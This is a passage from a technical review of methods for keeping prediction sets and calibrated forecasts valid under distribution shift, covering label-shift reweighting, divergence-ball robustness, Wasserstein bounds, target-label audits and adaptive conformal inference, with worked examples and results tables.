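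Podkopaev and Ramdas apply the formula to binned forecasts. They prove that the error in each bin, summed over the classes, is at most

2κ × (error on the source) + 2 × (largest error in a weight) / (smallest nonzero weight),

where κ is the largest weight divided by the smallest nonzero one. In the flu example κ is 4, so the source error can grow at most eightfold. They also tested the correction on forecasts of whether a wine is good, after raising the share of good wines from 20% to 50%. The reweighted bins were approximately calibrated and the original ones were not.

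Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues, in *LaSCal* (2024), estimate how badly calibrated a model is on the target without any target labels. For a class c and a bin of forecasts, they use

true rate ≈ w(c) × (share of source cases in the bin with label c) / (share of target cases in the bin).

For flu among patients with a fever, this is 2.5 × 0.10/0.30, again 83%. The estimated calibration error is the average gap between these rates and the forecasts. Under label shift, this estimate converges to the true error as both samples grow. LaSCal chooses the temperature that minimizes the estimate.

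This temperature improves the forecasts but can't always calibrate them. In the flu example, the correct forecast rises from 56% to 83% with a fever and from 12% to 36% without one. A temperature that raises the first forecast lowers the second, because it pushes both away from 50%. Reweighting each bin can raise both.

Popordanoska and colleagues tested LaSCal on everyday images, wildlife photographs and product reviews, again with shifts made by resampling. Its average calibration error was the lowest of the methods compared or about equal to the lowest. Real differences between tasks can be harder to correct. In Afrin and Shihab's study of language-model judges, a correction that assumes label shift made the average Brier score worse.

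### Rankings and maps

Some methods allow P(X | Y) to change as well. *Conformal Prediction Under Generalized Covariate Shift with Posterior Drift* (Wang and Qiao, 2025) assumes that the shift preserves rankings. If one patient is more likely than another to have a disease in the source population, the same must be true in the target. For example, smokers' risk might rise or fall, but it must stay higher than that of otherwise similar non-smokers.

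This assumption isn't enough without target labels. If two groups have disease rates of 40% and 60% in the source, their rates in the target could be 5% and 10%, or 80% and 90%, with the same distribution of inputs. Wang and Qiao therefore take a small labelled sample from the target, pool it with the source cases, and weight the cases within each class by the density ratio of X given Y. The ranking assumption implies that probabilities learned from the source still put cases in the right order, so only the thresholds have to change. If the assumption is false but the ratios are correct, coverage should survive, since the argument for coverage uses only the ratios, but the sets may be larger than necessary.

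The simulation used three classes, 1,500 source cases, 300 labelled target cases and a coverage target of 90%. Average coverage was 90.3% with estimated weights, compared with 81.1% for weighted source cases alone and 88.5% for ordinary conformal prediction on the labelled target cases. On maternal health data with artificially changed labels, the corresponding figures were 89.8%, 83.4% and 85.4%.

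The shortfall of ordinary conformal prediction is odd, because its guarantee holds at any sample size. A likely reason is that the threshold formula places the new case's weight at plus infinity, although a high score here means a good fit. This makes the threshold slightly too strict, especially for small samples. The comparison therefore probably overstates the benefit of adding source cases.

Ge, Mukherjee and Fan (2024), in *Optimal Aggregation of Prediction Intervals under Unsupervised Domain Shift*, describe a joint shift that can be corrected without target labels. They assume that a map T turns target inputs into source inputs, such as one that converts night-time photographs into daytime ones, and that Y given x in the target has the same distribution as Y given T(x) in the source. The user can then build an interval at T(x) and use it for x. The authors prove that coverage misses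 the intended level by at most a sampling error plus a multiple of the average distance between the estimated map and the true one.

The right map is hard to find. If inputs are uniform between 0 and 1 in both populations, leaving every input alone matches the two distributions, but so does replacing x with 1 − x. These maps imply different input-output relations, and unlabelled data can't show which is right. The user needs another reason to choose one, such as a belief that the shift moved the inputs as little as possible.

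### Pseudo-labels

Adding noise to a photograph of a cat changes the input but not the correct label. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) study such shifts in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*. They assume that the label frequencies stay the same and that the inputs of each class move only a limited distance. The user runs the classifier on unlabelled target inputs and calibrates on its predictions, called pseudo-labels, as if they were true labels.

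The classifier's margin is the amount by which its output for the true class exceeds its highest output for any other class. If moving an input by one unit changes the margin by at most L, then

coverage ≥ 1−α − (source loss) − L × (average distance moved).

The source loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and less than 1 for a correct one with a small margin. With an 80% target, a source loss of 0.1 and a shift term of 0.2, the method guarantees only 50% coverage. It therefore avoids the impossibility result by combining a limit on how the input-output relation can change with a weaker guarantee. If the label frequencies also change, the guarantee falls further, by the total variation distance between the old and new frequencies.

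Pseudo-labels usually make the threshold too low, because the predicted label always has the best score. The sets then contain at most one label, barring ties, so coverage can't exceed the classifier's accuracy. Siahkali and colleagues therefore replace the pseudo-label with a random label whenever the classifier is too uncertain, which raises the threshold. They use labelled source data to set the uncertainty cutoff. They prove that coverage is never lower than with plain pseudo-labels, but not that it reaches 1−α.

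The table shows coverage on images with altered appearance and added noise. The target was 80%, and mean set sizes are in brackets.

| Dataset and noise level | Source labels | Pseudo-labels | Partly random labels | Target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.7 | 72.1% | 78.4% | 90.1% (0.97) | 79.8% (0.81) |
| MNIST, 2.0 | 23.9% | 33.4% | 52.5% (2.27) | 80.3% (5.52) |
| CIFAR-10, 0.9 | 51.5% | 49.5% | 90.9% (3.84) | 79.8% (2.34) |
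| CIFAR-10, 1.5 | 30.0% | 29.1% | 78.4% (4.84) | 80.0% (5.06) |
| CIFAR-100, 0.3 | 75.4% | 42.0% | 93.1% (15.23) | 79.6% (5.76) |

Plain pseudo-labels did worse than old source labels on both CIFAR datasets. Random labels helped a lot, but coverage ranged from 52.5% to 93.1%. A user without target labels wouldn't know what coverage to expect.

### Weights from optimal transport

*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (Correia and Louizos, 2025) makes no assumption about the type of shift. Its method uses the scores that a classifier assigns to every possible label. Even when the true label is unknown, its score must lie between the smallest and largest scores for that input. The unlabelled inputs therefore give lower and upper limits on the target's score distribution.

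From these limits, Correia and Louizos derive an upper bound on the gap between source and target coverage, averaged over all coverage levels from 0 to 100%. They then weight the calibration cases to minimize this bound. The bound is valid under any shift, but it can be very loose. If a classifier gives one class a probability near 1 and the others almost none, the smallest score is near 0 and the largest near 1, so the limits exclude very little. A small average gap also doesn't rule out a large gap at the 90% level. They also derive bounds for single levels, but found them less useful for choosing weights.

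A second version narrows the limits by replacing the smallest score with the score of a label drawn from the model's own probabilities, and the largest with the score of a label drawn uniformly at random. The true score distribution usually lay between these limits in the experiments, but nothing guarantees this. It would fall outside them if the model were so confidently wrong that the true label fit worse than a random one.

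The experiments used 300 labelled source cases and 300 unlabelled target cases, and aimed for 90% coverage. ImageNet-C contains images from 1,000 classes, distorted by effects such as noise and fog, and iWildCam contains photographs from wildlife cameras.

| Test data | No weights | Estimated density ratio | Smallest and largest scores | Model and random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 79.6% | 80.3% | 85.2% | 88.2% |
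| ImageNet-C, mild | 78.7% | 84.0% | 92.7% | 94.8% |
| ImageNet-C, severe | 29.8% | 48.2% | 74.7% | 84.0% |
| ImageNet-C, severe, with label shift | 29.8% | 47.9% | 75.3% | 84.5% |

The gains are large, and adding a label shift hardly changed them. A competing method that adjusts the threshold using the model's uncertainty reached 86.1% on the severe distortions but only 31.2% when the label frequencies also changed.

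However, the 84.0% coverage on severe distortions required sets averaging 266 labels. By the argument behind the K(1−α) bound, sets of that size can't guarantee more than 26.6% coverage if the relation can change in any way. The rest of the coverage depends on the true labels still being among those that the model considers fairly likely. The weights can also make sets needlessly large when little has changed. On the mild distortions, the second version returned 29 labels on average, when about 11 would have given 90% coverage. Correia and Louizos advise users to check for a shift before applying the method.

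## Guarantees that assume a limit on how far the relation changes

Even when the form of a change in the relation is unknown, it may be reasonable to assume the change is small. A limit on its size excludes the extreme targets behind the K(1−α) bound, such as a hospital where every patient has the same disease, so prediction sets can be smaller. The user has to choose how to measure the change and the largest change to guard against.

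### Raising the coverage level

Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, guard against every joint shift up to a given size. They measure the size with an f-divergence. Let r be the whole-case ratio, Q/P, and let f be a convex function with f(1) = 0. Then

D(Q‖P) = average of f(r) over the source.

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as r moves away from 1. Choosing f(r) = r log r gives the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, and f(r) = ½|r − 1| gives the total variation distance. The target distributions whose divergence from the source is at most ρ form a ball of radius ρ around the source.

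Suppose a threshold covers a share β of source cases. The smallest change that lowers coverage from β to z multiplies the probability of every hit by z/β and the probability of every miss by (1−z)/(1−β). Coverage of z is therefore possible within the ball if

β f(z/β) + (1−β) f((1−z)/(1−β)) ≤ ρ.

The smallest such z, written g(β), is the worst coverage in the ball. The user raises β until g(β) reaches 1−α, then runs ordinary conformal prediction at level β. The required level depends only on f, ρ and α, so it is the same for every model and dataset.

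With a 90% target and the KL divergence, a level of 95% protects against a radius of

0.9 log(0.9/0.95) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.05) = 0.021.

In the worst target in this ball, 10% of cases are misses, twice the 5% in the source. A radius of 0.14 requires a level of 99%, and misses can become ten times as common as in the source. The table shows the effect on the intervals in the two-group example, where group A makes up 80% of the source.

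| Limit on the shift | Level needed for 90% coverage | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|
| No shift | 90% | ±1 |
| KL divergence 0.021 | 95% | ±1.5 |
| KL divergence 0.14 | 99% | ±1.9 |
| Total variation 0.05 | 95% | ±1.5 |
| Total variation 0.1 | 100% | every answer |

*Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) states that for total variation, g(β) is β − ρ, or zero if that is negative. The worst target moves probability ρ from the hits to the misses, so the level must be 90% plus ρ. When the radius ρ is 0.1, the level reaches 100%. The set then has to contain every answer, because no finite calibration sample can establish a score that new cases will never exceed.

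The KL divergence allows smaller sets partly because it excludes some targets. It is infinite whenever the target produces scores that never occur in the source. When group B's errors grow from between 0 and 2 to between 0 and 4, half of them exceed 2, so no KL ball contains this change. The theory of Cauchois and colleagues covers only divergences that are infinite in such cases, which leaves out total variation.

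If the true divergence is at most ρ, coverage is at least 1−α minus a small term for the finite sample. At a level of 95% with 1,000 calibration cases, this term is 0.13 percentage points, and raising the level slightly removes it. If the true divergence exceeds ρ, the guarantee weakens gradually. A user who sets ρ to 0.021 when the true divergence is 0.14 still gets at least 80% coverage, whereas coverage could fall to 71% without any adjustment.

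### A radius from the source data

To choose ρ, Cauchois and colleagues search the labelled source data for inputs on which coverage is low. For each of many random directions in the input space, they find the slab of inputs with the worst coverage among slabs containing at least a set share of the cases, such as a third. They then raise the threshold until coverage reaches 1−α in the worst slab for most directions, and set ρ to the radius that corresponds to this threshold. A faster version examines only the direction in which scores rise most steeply, which it finds by regression.

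In the two-group example, the worst fifth of the inputs is group B, where 90% coverage requires a threshold of 1.8. This threshold covers 98% of the source, which corresponds to a KL radius of 0.084. But the search measures only how unevenly the model performs across inputs under the old relation. If group B grows to 80% of cases and its errors now range from 0 to 4, the same threshold covers only 56%.

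In one set of experiments, Cauchois and colleagues used nine regression datasets with artificial input shifts and a 95% coverage target. They fixed a radius of 0.01 for the chi-squared divergence, f(r) = (r − 1)², which raised the level to about 97%. On five of the datasets, this brought average coverage above 95%, while ordinary conformal prediction fell short. One of the five was the airfoil data, where the divergence between the original and shifted data was 3.65, far outside the ball of radius 0.01. This is possible because a large shift can reduce coverage less than the worst shift in a small ball does.

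Cauchois and colleagues also tested the method on new images that other researchers had collected by repeating the procedures used to build CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two standard datasets. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 88% of the new CIFAR-10 images when the target was 95%, and 80% of the new ImageNet images when the target was 90%. The robust sets had higher coverage however the radius was chosen, and they weren't much larger. But Cauchois and colleagues point out that the real shift probably didn't have the structure their search assumes.

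A drop in coverage puts a lower limit on the size of the shift. A fall from 90% to 80%, for example, requires a KL divergence of at least 0.044. The user needs target labels to measure the drop, however, and the true divergence may be much larger than this minimum.

### Reweighting before applying the limit

A ball around the whole joint distribution also guards against changes in the inputs, which the user can observe and correct. This can be very costly. When group B grows from 20% to 80% of cases and the relation stays fixed, the KL divergence is

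0.2 log(0.2/0.8) + 0.8 log(0.8/0.2) = 0.83.

A ball of this radius requires a level of 99.999%, which gives a finite prediction set only with more than 100,000 calibration cases. Weighted conformal prediction handles the same shift with a threshold of 1.75.

Ai and Ren therefore reweight to correct for the change in the inputs and apply the ball only to the distribution of Y given X. Their algorithm estimates the density ratio with a classifier, finds the raised level β from f, ρ and α, and runs weighted conformal prediction at level β. It splits the target inputs in two so that the ratio used for an input's prediction set is never estimated from that input.

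With ρ = 0, this is ordinary weighted conformal prediction. If all the density ratios equal 1, it reduces to the method of Cauchois and colleagues.

The theorem assumes that the density ratio is known and that, at every input, the divergence between the new and old distributions of Y is at most ρ. Coverage on the target is then at least 1−α, provided that g(1) ≥ 1−α, so that some level is high enough. For the KL divergence, this condition holds for any radius ρ. For total variation, Ai and Ren print the condition as α ≥ ρ/2, but their definition of the distance, f(r) = ½|r − 1|, gives g(1) = 1 − ρ, so the condition is α ≥ ρ. With a 90% target, the radius can therefore be at most 0.1, whereas the printed condition would allow 0.2.

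The proof uses an imagined target with the new inputs but the old relation. Weighted conformal prediction covers at least a share β of its cases. The argument about hits and misses limits how far the new relation can lower coverage at each input. Because the function g is convex, coverage averaged over inputs is at least g(β), which is 1−α. The same bound holds if the divergence is at most ρ only on average over target inputs, because this average equals the divergence between the imagined target and the real one. So the relation may change a lot for a few inputs if it changes little for the rest.

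In the shift to 80% B, a KL radius of 0.021 raises the level to 95% and the threshold from 1.75 to 1.875. Suppose the share of group B cases with errors above 1.5 rises from 25% to 34%, a divergence of 0.020. The old threshold then covers 86.4% of all cases and the new one covers 93.2%. Coverage with the new threshold stays above 90% because the radius also allows for changes that would lower it more.

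Errors in the estimated density ratio matter more with the ball than without it. Without the ball, the maximum loss of coverage is half the mean absolute error in the ratio. Ai and Ren prove a bound that multiplies this loss by the slope of g at the raised level. For a 90% target, the slope is 1.4 at a radius of 0.021 and 3.8 at a radius of 0.14. Ai and Ren also offer a doubly robust version, in which the loss depends on the product of the error in the ratio and the error in a second model of the scores.

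### Tests of the combined method

Ai and Ren first simulated data with 50 inputs and an output equal to a linear function of those inputs plus normal noise. They shifted the average of two inputs by 0.1, 0.5 or 0.8. They also changed the relation by making noise values beyond ±1.86 about 1.6 times as common, a KL divergence of 0.01. Each of the 100 runs used 1,000 calibration cases and a 90% coverage target.

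Ordinary and weighted conformal prediction both fell short of 90% coverage. With the radius set to the true value of 0.01, the combined method had almost exactly 90%, partly because the simulated change is nearly the worst that this radius allows. Most real changes would leave coverage higher. In the simulation, noise stays within ±1.86 in about 93.7% of source cases, which is the level the method requires at this radius, and in 90% of target cases.

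The method of Cauchois and colleagues often returned infinite intervals in these simulations. Ai and Ren set the method's radius to ρ plus an estimate of the divergence between the old and new inputs. In the largest shift, the true value of this sum is 0.65, which requires a level of 99.994% and about 17,000 calibration cases.

They then used four real datasets with an 80% coverage target. For the income data, they trained a model on people in New York and predicted whether people in South Dakota earned at least $50,000. For the second dataset, they trained on a study of how people share news headlines about Covid-19 and tested on a replication of it. The third dataset, on students, was partly artificial. The fourth task was to predict household wealth from satellite images. The table gives the KL radii they tried and the levels these imply.

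| Data | Radii | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.001 to 0.04 | 81.7% to 89.6% |
| Income | 0.005 to 0.04 | 83.8% to 89.6% |
| Covid-19 headlines | 0.005 to 0.04 | 83.8% to 89.6% |
| Satellite images | 0.1 to 0.18 | 93.5% to 96.1% |

On all four, ordinary and weighted conformal prediction covered less than 80%, and the ball around the joint distribution made the prediction sets much too large. The combined method's coverage stayed close to 80% for a wide range of radii. However, the range for the satellite images starts well above where the others end, and a user cannot tell from the unlabelled data which range to try.

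### A bound based on Wasserstein distance

Xu and colleagues measure the change by the Wasserstein distance W, the area between the cumulative curves of the source and target scores. If the density of the source scores is never higher than L, then for a large calibration sample

gap between coverage and 1−α ≤ √(2LW).

There is a short geometric proof. Suppose the two curves are a height K apart at the threshold. The source curve's slope never exceeds L, so in one direction the gap takes a distance of at least K/L to close. The area between the curves therefore includes a triangle with height K and base K/L, so W is at least K²/(2L).

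Reweighting removes the input part of W but leaves the relation part, which can be large. In the target with 80% B and errors between 0 and 4, B's errors are one unit larger on average than under the old relation, so W is 0.8. The reweighted source scores have a density of at most 0.6. The bound is

√(2 × 0.6 × 0.8) = 0.98,

whereas the actual gap is 0.35 and the total variation distance is 0.40. Total variation thus guarantees at least 50% coverage in this example, and the Wasserstein bound guarantees nothing.

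The Wasserstein bound is better than the total variation bound when many scores move a very short distance. Suppose the source scores are uniform between 0 and 1, and the target scores are the same scores rounded to the nearest hundredth. The total variation distance is 1, its largest possible value, because exact hundredths have probability zero in the source. The Wasserstein distance is only 0.0025, so coverage can differ from the intended level by at most seven percentage points.

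Xu and colleagues also checked how well different distances track real coverage gaps. On five of six datasets, the Wasserstein distance had a higher rank correlation with the gap than total variation did, and its correlation ranged from 0.57 to 0.90 across all six. But they averaged the gap over coverage levels from 10% to 90%. Such an average is close to what the area between the curves measures, so the test favours the Wasserstein distance and is less informative for a user who cares only about 90% coverage.

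### Training a model to reduce the relation part

The relation part of the distance depends on the model's errors, so training can reduce it. Xu and colleagues assume that the user has labelled data from several sources, such as ten road segments, and that the target is a mixture of these sources in unknown proportions. The calibration sample pools data from all the sources.

During training, the method takes each source in turn and reweights the calibration scores to match that source's inputs. If the relation were the same everywhere, the reweighted scores would have the same distribution as the source's own scores. The method measures the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions for each source, multiplies these distances by a constant, and adds them to the usual prediction loss. The model therefore learns to make errors of similar size in every source. After training, the user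 runs weighted conformal prediction.

The tests covered airfoil noise, traffic speeds in three areas, and flu-like illness in the United States and Japan. Over coverage levels from 10% to 90%, the average gap between actual and target coverage was 3.2 percentage points. The prediction sets were on average 37% smaller than those of a worst-case method that guards against every mixture of the sources. Ordinary and weighted conformal prediction gave even smaller sets, but their coverage was further from the target. A larger constant in the loss narrows the gap but widens the sets, because it makes the errors of Xu and colleagues' model more alike and the model somewhat less accurate.

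The 3.2 points are an average over experiments, not a guarantee. Xu and colleagues guarantee coverage of at least 1−α minus the largest gap in any of the labelled sources. When they gave the worst-case method this same lower target, their own sets were on average 26.9% smaller than its sets. Their sets were smaller on four of the six datasets, about the same size on the Seattle traffic data, and larger on the airfoil data, where only 500 calibration cases were available for estimating densities over five inputs.

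The main benefit of reweighting was smaller sets. At an 80% target, the sets were 28% smaller with weights than without, but the average gap was larger, at 3.1 points instead of 2.3. On the Seattle data, the weights increased the Wasserstein distance because the change in inputs had partly cancelled the effect of the change in the relation, as in the earlier example where reweighting made coverage worse.

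### Protection against a named class of joint shifts

Assuming the target is a mixture of known sources restricts its form rather than its distance from the source. Bairaktari, Wu and Wu (2025) generalize this approach in *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction*. The user chooses d functions of the input and the answer together, and the method maintains coverage on every target whose whole-case ratio is a weighted sum of those functions.

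The method extends that of Gibbs and colleagues, whose functions depend only on the input. Here the threshold q(x, y) can also vary with the answer, and the set for a new input x includes each answer y whose score is at most q(x, y). As before, the fit makes the share of hits approximately 1−α under every weighting in the family. If the weighting is the whole-case ratio, that share is the coverage on the target.

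In the earlier example, two equally common groups of patients have disease rates of 40% and 60%. Suppose that in the target, the second group makes up 80% of patients and its disease rate is 90%. Suppose also that the model uses a scan, and that within each group, scans of sick patients look the same as before, as do scans of healthy patients. The user chooses four functions, one for each combination of group and disease status. The whole-case ratio is 2.4 for sick patients in the second group and 0.4 for everyone else, so it is a weighted sum of these functions. Coverage therefore holds on this target even though the user doesn't know the new disease rates or the new mix of groups.

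The sets are useful only if the scans are informative. If the model saw only the group, the disease rates could change in any way, and by the K(1−α) bound the sets would have to include at least 1.8 of the two answers on average.

Bairaktari and colleagues prove that the coverage error is at most the largest ratio times a term that shrinks like √(d/n). The bound contains an unspecified constant, so a user can't certify a particular threshold with it. A slower version of the method refits the threshold for every new case and every candidate answer. Its coverage error, averaged over calibration samples, is at most d/(n+1) times the expected largest ratio. For the four functions above and 1,000 calibration cases, that is about one percentage point. Both results require continuous scores, which the user can ensure by adding a little random noise.

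One experiment predicted incomes in up to 31 American states and aimed for 90% coverage, or a similar fixed level, in each. The model's inputs didn't include the person's state, so the method used a classifier to estimate the probability of each state from the other data and the income. On average over states, its coverage was closer to the target than that of the competing methods. In a second experiment, on toxic comments, the method was the most accurate when the calibration sample had more than about 500 comments per group. With 250 per group, separate thresholds for toxic and non-toxic comments did better. The income experiment is a useful test because coverage within a state is the same as coverage after a shift to that state alone. But its calibration sample included labelled cases from every state, so it didn't test a shift to an unseen state.

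Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Valid and Efficient Uncertainty Quantification for Federated Joint Shift*, consider hospitals or other clients that differ in both their inputs and their input-output relation but can't share raw data. A central server builds a summary of the score distribution across all clients. Each client weights calibration scores by comparing its own score distribution with the summary. Coverage is valid up to an error that shrinks as the calibration sample and the summary grow. On four benchmarks, the method maintained coverage and was 12.64% more efficient than the best competitor.

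These weights can correct a change in the relation because they depend on scores, which require true answers. A hospital can therefore estimate them from its own labelled cases, but not from unlabelled charts alone.

### Where the limit comes from

The main objection to all these guarantees is that source data and unlabelled target inputs can't show how large the limit should be. In the shift to 80% B, group B's errors could shrink to between 0 and 1, which gives a KL divergence of 0.69 in that group, or grow to between 0 and 4, which gives an infinite one, and the inputs would be the same in both cases. Cauchois and colleagues describe the right level of robustness as an open question. Some users might set the limit by the size of the input shift, but this assumes that the size of the input shift predicts how far the relation changes.

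Ai and Ren suggest using a small labelled sample from the target to estimate an upper limit for ρ, and prove that their guarantee still holds if the estimate is independent of the other data and at least as large as the true value. With few labels, it is hard to ensure that the estimate is large enough, because the theorem involves the divergence at every input and the sample may contain no two cases with the same input.

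When target labels are unavailable, Ai and Ren propose trying a series of radii and seeing how the prediction sets grow. This sensitivity analysis shows how much the relation could change before a conclusion fails, not how much it has changed. Suppose that, in the shift to 80% B, an engineer can tolerate errors of up to 1.9. Under the old relation, 96% of target cases meet this limit. Coverage then stays at or above 90% for any KL radius up to 0.034, at which errors above 1.9 could be two and a half times as common. The engineer can judge whether a larger change is plausible.

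Sensitivity analysis is common in medicine, where researchers often have to predict how untreated patients would have fared with a drug from the records of treated patients. Doctors may have decided whom to treat partly on signs they didn't record, such as frailty. If so, treated and untreated patients with the same chart could respond differently to the drug. Researchers get the density ratio from the charts, and ρ limits the influence of the unrecorded signs. Ai and Ren set up their student data the same way. They hid two of the ten recorded characteristics from the model and predicted how students who had not received a psychological intervention would have done with it.

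Older methods for this problem cap the ratio Q(y | x)/P(y | x) itself. With a 90% target, a cap of 2 requires a level of 95%, as does a KL radius of 0.021, and a cap of 10 requires 99%. A cap is easier to discuss with a doctor, who may have a view on whether frailty could double the frequency of an outcome. But a single rare outcome with a very high ratio exceeds the cap, even though it may add little to the KL divergence.

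## Guarantees that use labels from the new setting

With labels from the target, the user can measure the model's current errors directly, without estimating a density ratio or guessing how far the relation has changed. In the target where group B makes up 80% of cases and its errors range from 0 to 4, ordinary conformal prediction on a large sample of target labels gives the correct threshold of 3.5.

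Han and colleagues conclude that a user who can't justify an assumption linking source and target needs target labels to get useful prediction sets. The main drawback is that getting these labels often requires a specialist's time or a long wait.

### How many labels a threshold needs

If the user labels n cases drawn at random from the new setting and calibrates on them, the usual rank argument applies. With a 90% coverage target, average coverage is then at least 90%, however the inputs and the input-output relation have changed. Nine labels are enough for a finite threshold at that target.

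But nine labels guarantee little about coverage for the particular sample a user has. The threshold is the largest of the nine scores, so coverage is below 90% if all nine fall among the lowest 90% of target scores. This happens with probability 0.9⁹, or 39%. Coverage is below 80% in 13% of samples.

A user may instead want 95% confidence that coverage is at least 90%. If the threshold is the largest of n scores, coverage falls below 90% with probability 0.9ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at n = 29. With enough more labels, the user can choose a lower score. The kth smallest score gives coverage below 90% only when at least k of the n scores fall among the lowest 90% of target scores, so the user chooses the smallest k for which the probability of this is at most 5%.

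| Target labels | Standard deviation of coverage, ordinary threshold | Average coverage, 95%-confidence threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9.0 points | 100% (infinite threshold) |
| 29 | 5.4 points | 96.7% |
| 100 | 3.0 points | 95.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.9 points | 91.5% |

With few labels, the price of confidence is a set that usually covers more than the user asked for.

Labels from the new setting correct calibrated probabilities in the same way. In the earlier example, the forecast was 60% for a group whose true disease rate was 90%. Among 100 newly labelled patients from that group, the observed rate would be close to 90%, with a standard deviation of three percentage points. Even a handful of labels can help if the correction has only one parameter, as in the temperature scaling used for the language-model judges.

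### An audit of every class

To protect every class, Han and colleagues propose an audit that gives each of the K classes its own threshold, with confidence 1−δ in all of them together:

1. Label some target cases and group them by their true class. Compute the score of the true label for each case.
2. Allow each class an error probability of δ/(2K).
3. If a class has m cases and (1−α)ᵐ is greater than δ/(2K), set its threshold to infinity.
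4. Otherwise, find the smallest k for which m independent trials, each with success probability 1−α, produce k or more successes with probability at most δ/(2K). The k-th smallest score in the class is its threshold.

With probability at least 1−δ, coverage is then at least 1−α in every class. Coverage falls below 1−α in a class only if k or more of its scores lie below the ideal threshold, and step 4 limits the probability of this to δ/(2K). Over K classes, these probabilities add up to at most δ/2. The remaining δ/2 is used to bound how far coverage can exceed the target.

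A finite threshold requires

m ≥ ln(δ/(2K)) / ln(1−α)

cases in the class. For ten classes, a 90% target and 95% confidence, this is 57 per class, or 570 in total. The number per class rises slowly with K, to 74 for 60 classes and 91 for 345.

These minimum counts make the threshold finite, but it may still be much too high. With 57 cases, the threshold is the largest score in the class, and coverage may be close to 100%. By the audit's formula, coverage in each of the ten classes is between 90% and about 95% with 1,000 cases per class, and between 90% and 92.5% with 4,000. Halving the maximum excess over 90% takes about four times as many labels.

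Han and colleagues prove a general version of this. For a fixed confidence and coverage target, the total number of labels needed to bring every threshold within ε of its ideal value is proportional to Kε⁻² log K. The factor K appears because each class needs its own sample, and the factor log K because all K thresholds must be within ε at the same time. The upper bound assumes that scores are not too sparse just above the ideal threshold.

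In the worst case, no method that sets one threshold per class can improve on this rate if it fixes the number of labels per class in advance. This holds even with full knowledge of the source and unlimited unlabelled inputs. Two targets can have the same inputs but ideal thresholds that differ by about ε, while the frequencies of their labelled cases also differ by only about ε. Telling the targets apart takes on the order of 1/ε² labels, just as it takes many tosses to tell a fair coin from a slightly biased one.

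Rare classes require even more labels, since the user usually can't pick out the cases of a class before labelling them. If a disease appears in 5% of scans, finding 57 examples takes about 1,140 randomly chosen scans. Han and colleagues simulated 345 classes, with the most common ten times as frequent as the rarest. They labelled random cases, enough for 91 per class if spread evenly, and on average 59% of the thresholds were still infinite.

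They also tested target labels on recordings of 60 human actions, performed by people who were not in the training data, and measured average coverage in the six classes with the lowest coverage. Separate thresholds from source labels achieved 79.3%, with 4.6 labels per prediction set. Ordinary calibration of each class on 19 target labels achieved 75.7%, with 7.0 labels per set, and overtook the source thresholds only at about 42 labels per class, or 2,520 in total. Even with all the available target labels, coverage was 83.6%, partly because the measure uses whichever classes did worst in a finite test sample. The audit's stronger guarantee required larger sets. With 79 labels per class, they were 4.4 times as large as those from ordinary calibration on the same labels, and with 149 they were still 2.3 times as large.

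When a shift is fairly mild, many labels from the old setting can be more useful than a few from the new setting. But the user needs some labels from the new setting to find out whether the shift is mild.

### Predicting where the model fails

A small labelled sample can also show which inputs the old model now handles badly. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) splits the target labels into two halves. The first half is used to train a second model to predict whether the old model's top answer is correct. This audit model can use the original inputs, the old model's confidence and, where available, the distance to the old training data. The second half is the calibration sample.

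One way to use the audit model's estimate, r(x), is to build new class probabilities from it. With two classes, the old model's answer gets probability r(x) and the other gets 1 − r(x). With more classes, one option is to divide 1 − r(x) among the other classes according to how often each was correct when the old model made the same wrong prediction. Ordinary conformal prediction then guarantees average coverage, even if the audit model is inaccurate.

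The other way is to group inputs by r(x) and apply the method of Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, so that coverage also holds among the cases the audit model considers unreliable. For the cases that really are unreliable, coverage is at least

1−α − (1+α) × (share of all cases in the wrong group) / (share of cases that are unreliable).

If 10% of cases are unreliable and the audit model puts 1% of all cases in the wrong group, the guaranteed coverage falls from the 90% target to 79%.

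Zhou and colleagues tested both versions on artificial data with five classes. The inputs had the same distribution before and after the shift, but for 10% of target cases the labels became much harder to predict. The table gives coverage on these hard cases, with the mean set size over all cases in brackets.

| Target labels | Old model | Retrained model | Audit, new probabilities | Audit, groups |
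|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 45.1% (1.24) | 81.1% (3.78) | 66.8% (1.91) | 74.1% (2.22) |
| 1,000 | 44.8% (1.19) | 67.6% (2.42) | 84.0% (1.76) | 90.2% (1.94) |
| 5,000 | 46.1% (1.21) | 73.2% (1.74) | 87.0% (1.71) | 90.7% (1.85) |

Average coverage was about 90% throughout because every method calibrated on target labels. The old model with a new threshold missed most of the hard cases, and more labels didn't change that. Retraining covered more of them, mainly by returning large sets for easy and hard cases alike. Zhou and colleagues describe the hard labels as uniformly random, but if they were, the old model's sets for these cases, which contained about 1.4 labels on average, would have covered only 28% of them. The sets covered more than that, so the labels must have kept some link to the inputs.

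The pattern was similar on photographs of ten kinds of object, where 10% of the target images had very low contrast. Among the images on which the old model was least reliable, coverage was 44% with the old model, 80% with a retrained model and 86% with the new probabilities. Sets from the retrained model averaged 7.3 labels, compared with 3.7 for those from the new probabilities. When low-contrast images made up 40% of the target, the old model's coverage on the least reliable images rose to 77%, because overall coverage could not reach 90% if so many cases were missed.

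The main weakness is the amount of data. With 200 labels, only 100 go to the audit model, and neither version came close to 90% on the hard cases.

### Labels that arrive over time

A labelled sample goes out of date when the target changes again. But if the true answer arrives soon after each prediction, as it does for a forecast of tomorrow's share prices, the user can keep adjusting.

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, do this by changing the level at which they calibrate. At step t, the threshold is the 1−αₜ quantile of the calibration scores. After the answer arrives, let errₜ be 1 if the set missed it and 0 otherwise. The next level is

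αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where γ is a fixed step size. With a 90% target and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.0045, which widens the next set, and a hit raises it by 0.0005. Nine hits cancel one miss.

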